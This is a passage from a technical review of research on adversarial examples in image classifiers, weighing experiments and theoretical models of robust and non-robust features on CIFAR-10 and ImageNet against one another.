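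Their test combines the two altered datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained one network on perturbed images with random new labels, so it should rely only on non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt through an adversarially trained network, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were separate, the network should do no better than guessing. As a control, they trained another network on labels shifted in a fixed order, which associates robust features with the wrong class. The budgets in the table are those of the adversarially trained network that rebuilt the images.

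| Dataset | New labels in training | Original test images | Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | Rebuilt, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifted | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Nine ImageNet classes | Random | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Nine ImageNet classes | Shifted | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

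Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine ImageNet classes. The control is only slightly more accurate than guessing on CIFAR-10 but about twice as accurate on the ImageNet classes, so the evidence for entanglement is much stronger on ImageNet.

The argument assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features, which is doubtful because, as noted earlier, networks trained on such images resist few strong attacks. Springer and colleagues also write that accuracy falls as the budget rises, but their figures show no such trend beyond a budget of 1/16, and the network trained with random labels becomes more accurate on the ImageNet classes.

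Another of their results conflicts with Li and Li's test. A standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 79.9% of images rebuilt through a slightly robust network, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt through another standard network. In Li and Li's test, standard networks did far better on images made through a standard network than through a robust one. The two studies used different training budgets and search settings, so the content of such images evidently depends on how researchers make them.

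Springer and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at a chosen class rarely transferred between standard networks, but transferred far more often when the source network had slight adversarial training. Under the patch model, a standard network should already be a good source for such attacks.

### Features tied to one kind of training

If non-robust features were simply components of photographs, we might expect networks trained for different tasks to find them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden parts, and diffusion models remove added noise.

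They used supervised networks to make a robust and a non-robust version of each training set, then trained new networks on each version with each method. To measure what the new networks had learned, they trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

| Dataset | Training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
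|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The lowest ratios Li, Wang and colleagues report for non-robust features are 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and 0.134 on Tiny ImageNet, although the second figure doesn't match the 0.074 they give for contrastive learning. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training rather than truly useful features.

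Another possible explanation is that the signal is small. The non-robust versions differ from unrelated photographs by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, about 4% of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image's variation. Detecting such a faint signal helps a supervised network predict labels, but representing it does little to help a network fill in missing parts of a picture.

But self-supervised learning can sometimes use a faint signal. When the researchers made the non-robust features with a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 41.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a supervised one reached only 22.18%. The same photographs can therefore yield different non-robust features depending on the training task. This is hard to reconcile with one fixed non-robust vector per class, although Li and Li's theorems cover only supervised training.

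The division between tasks is only partial. Classification accuracy was 78.51% without an attack. An attack on the contrastive network's usual training objective lowered it to 70.31%, and a simpler attack, which only pushed the image's representation away from the original, lowered it to 33.20%. An attack aimed directly at classification lowered it to 0.78%.

Robust components also proved hard to isolate. After standard training on robust versions of CIFAR-10, supervised networks withstood at most about 21% of strong attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the accuracy of self-supervised networks fell as low as 0.23%. Standard training on images that supposedly contain only robust features is therefore not enough to produce a robust network.

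### Additive models that remain plausible

For a small perturbation δ, a network's score is approximately additive around each image:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + w(x) · δ

Here s is the score of the attacker's target class minus the score of the correct class, and w(x) is the gradient of s at image x. This gradient is the sum w(x) = w̄ + r(x), where w̄ is the average gradient over all images and r(x) is the part specific to x. A universal perturbation mainly uses w̄, while an image-specific one can also use r(x).

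For a linear classifier, r(x) is zero, so a perturbation that moves one image towards a class moves every image towards it by the same amount. This applies to the trained classifiers in the models of Tsipras and colleagues and of Ilyas and colleagues. Such models can describe universal perturbations, but they do not explain why image-specific perturbations depend on their host image or why a new network learns so much more from them than from universal ones.

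The patch model faces the same difficulty, because its non-robust vectors work in any input and predict the label almost perfectly. It still reasonably describes datasets to which someone has added a fixed pattern for each class, as Caro and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. In ordinary photographs, it could at most describe the part of the vulnerability that universal perturbations exploit. Xiong and colleagues note that most formal results about data and robustness rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

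The sparse coding model of Allen-Zhu and Li is additive in another sense. Its robust and non-robust features share the same building blocks, which agrees with the entanglement that Springer and colleagues propose. But its damaging perturbation, −y · Mw*, is the same for every image of a class, so a network trained on that perturbation alone should classify clean images well. This does not fit the 23.2% that Park and colleagues measured. Images may share building blocks that networks mix in their weights, but this fits the experiments only if the mixture's effect varies with the host image. That is plausible in deep networks, where each image activates a different set of neurons, but Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems cover a network with one hidden layer.
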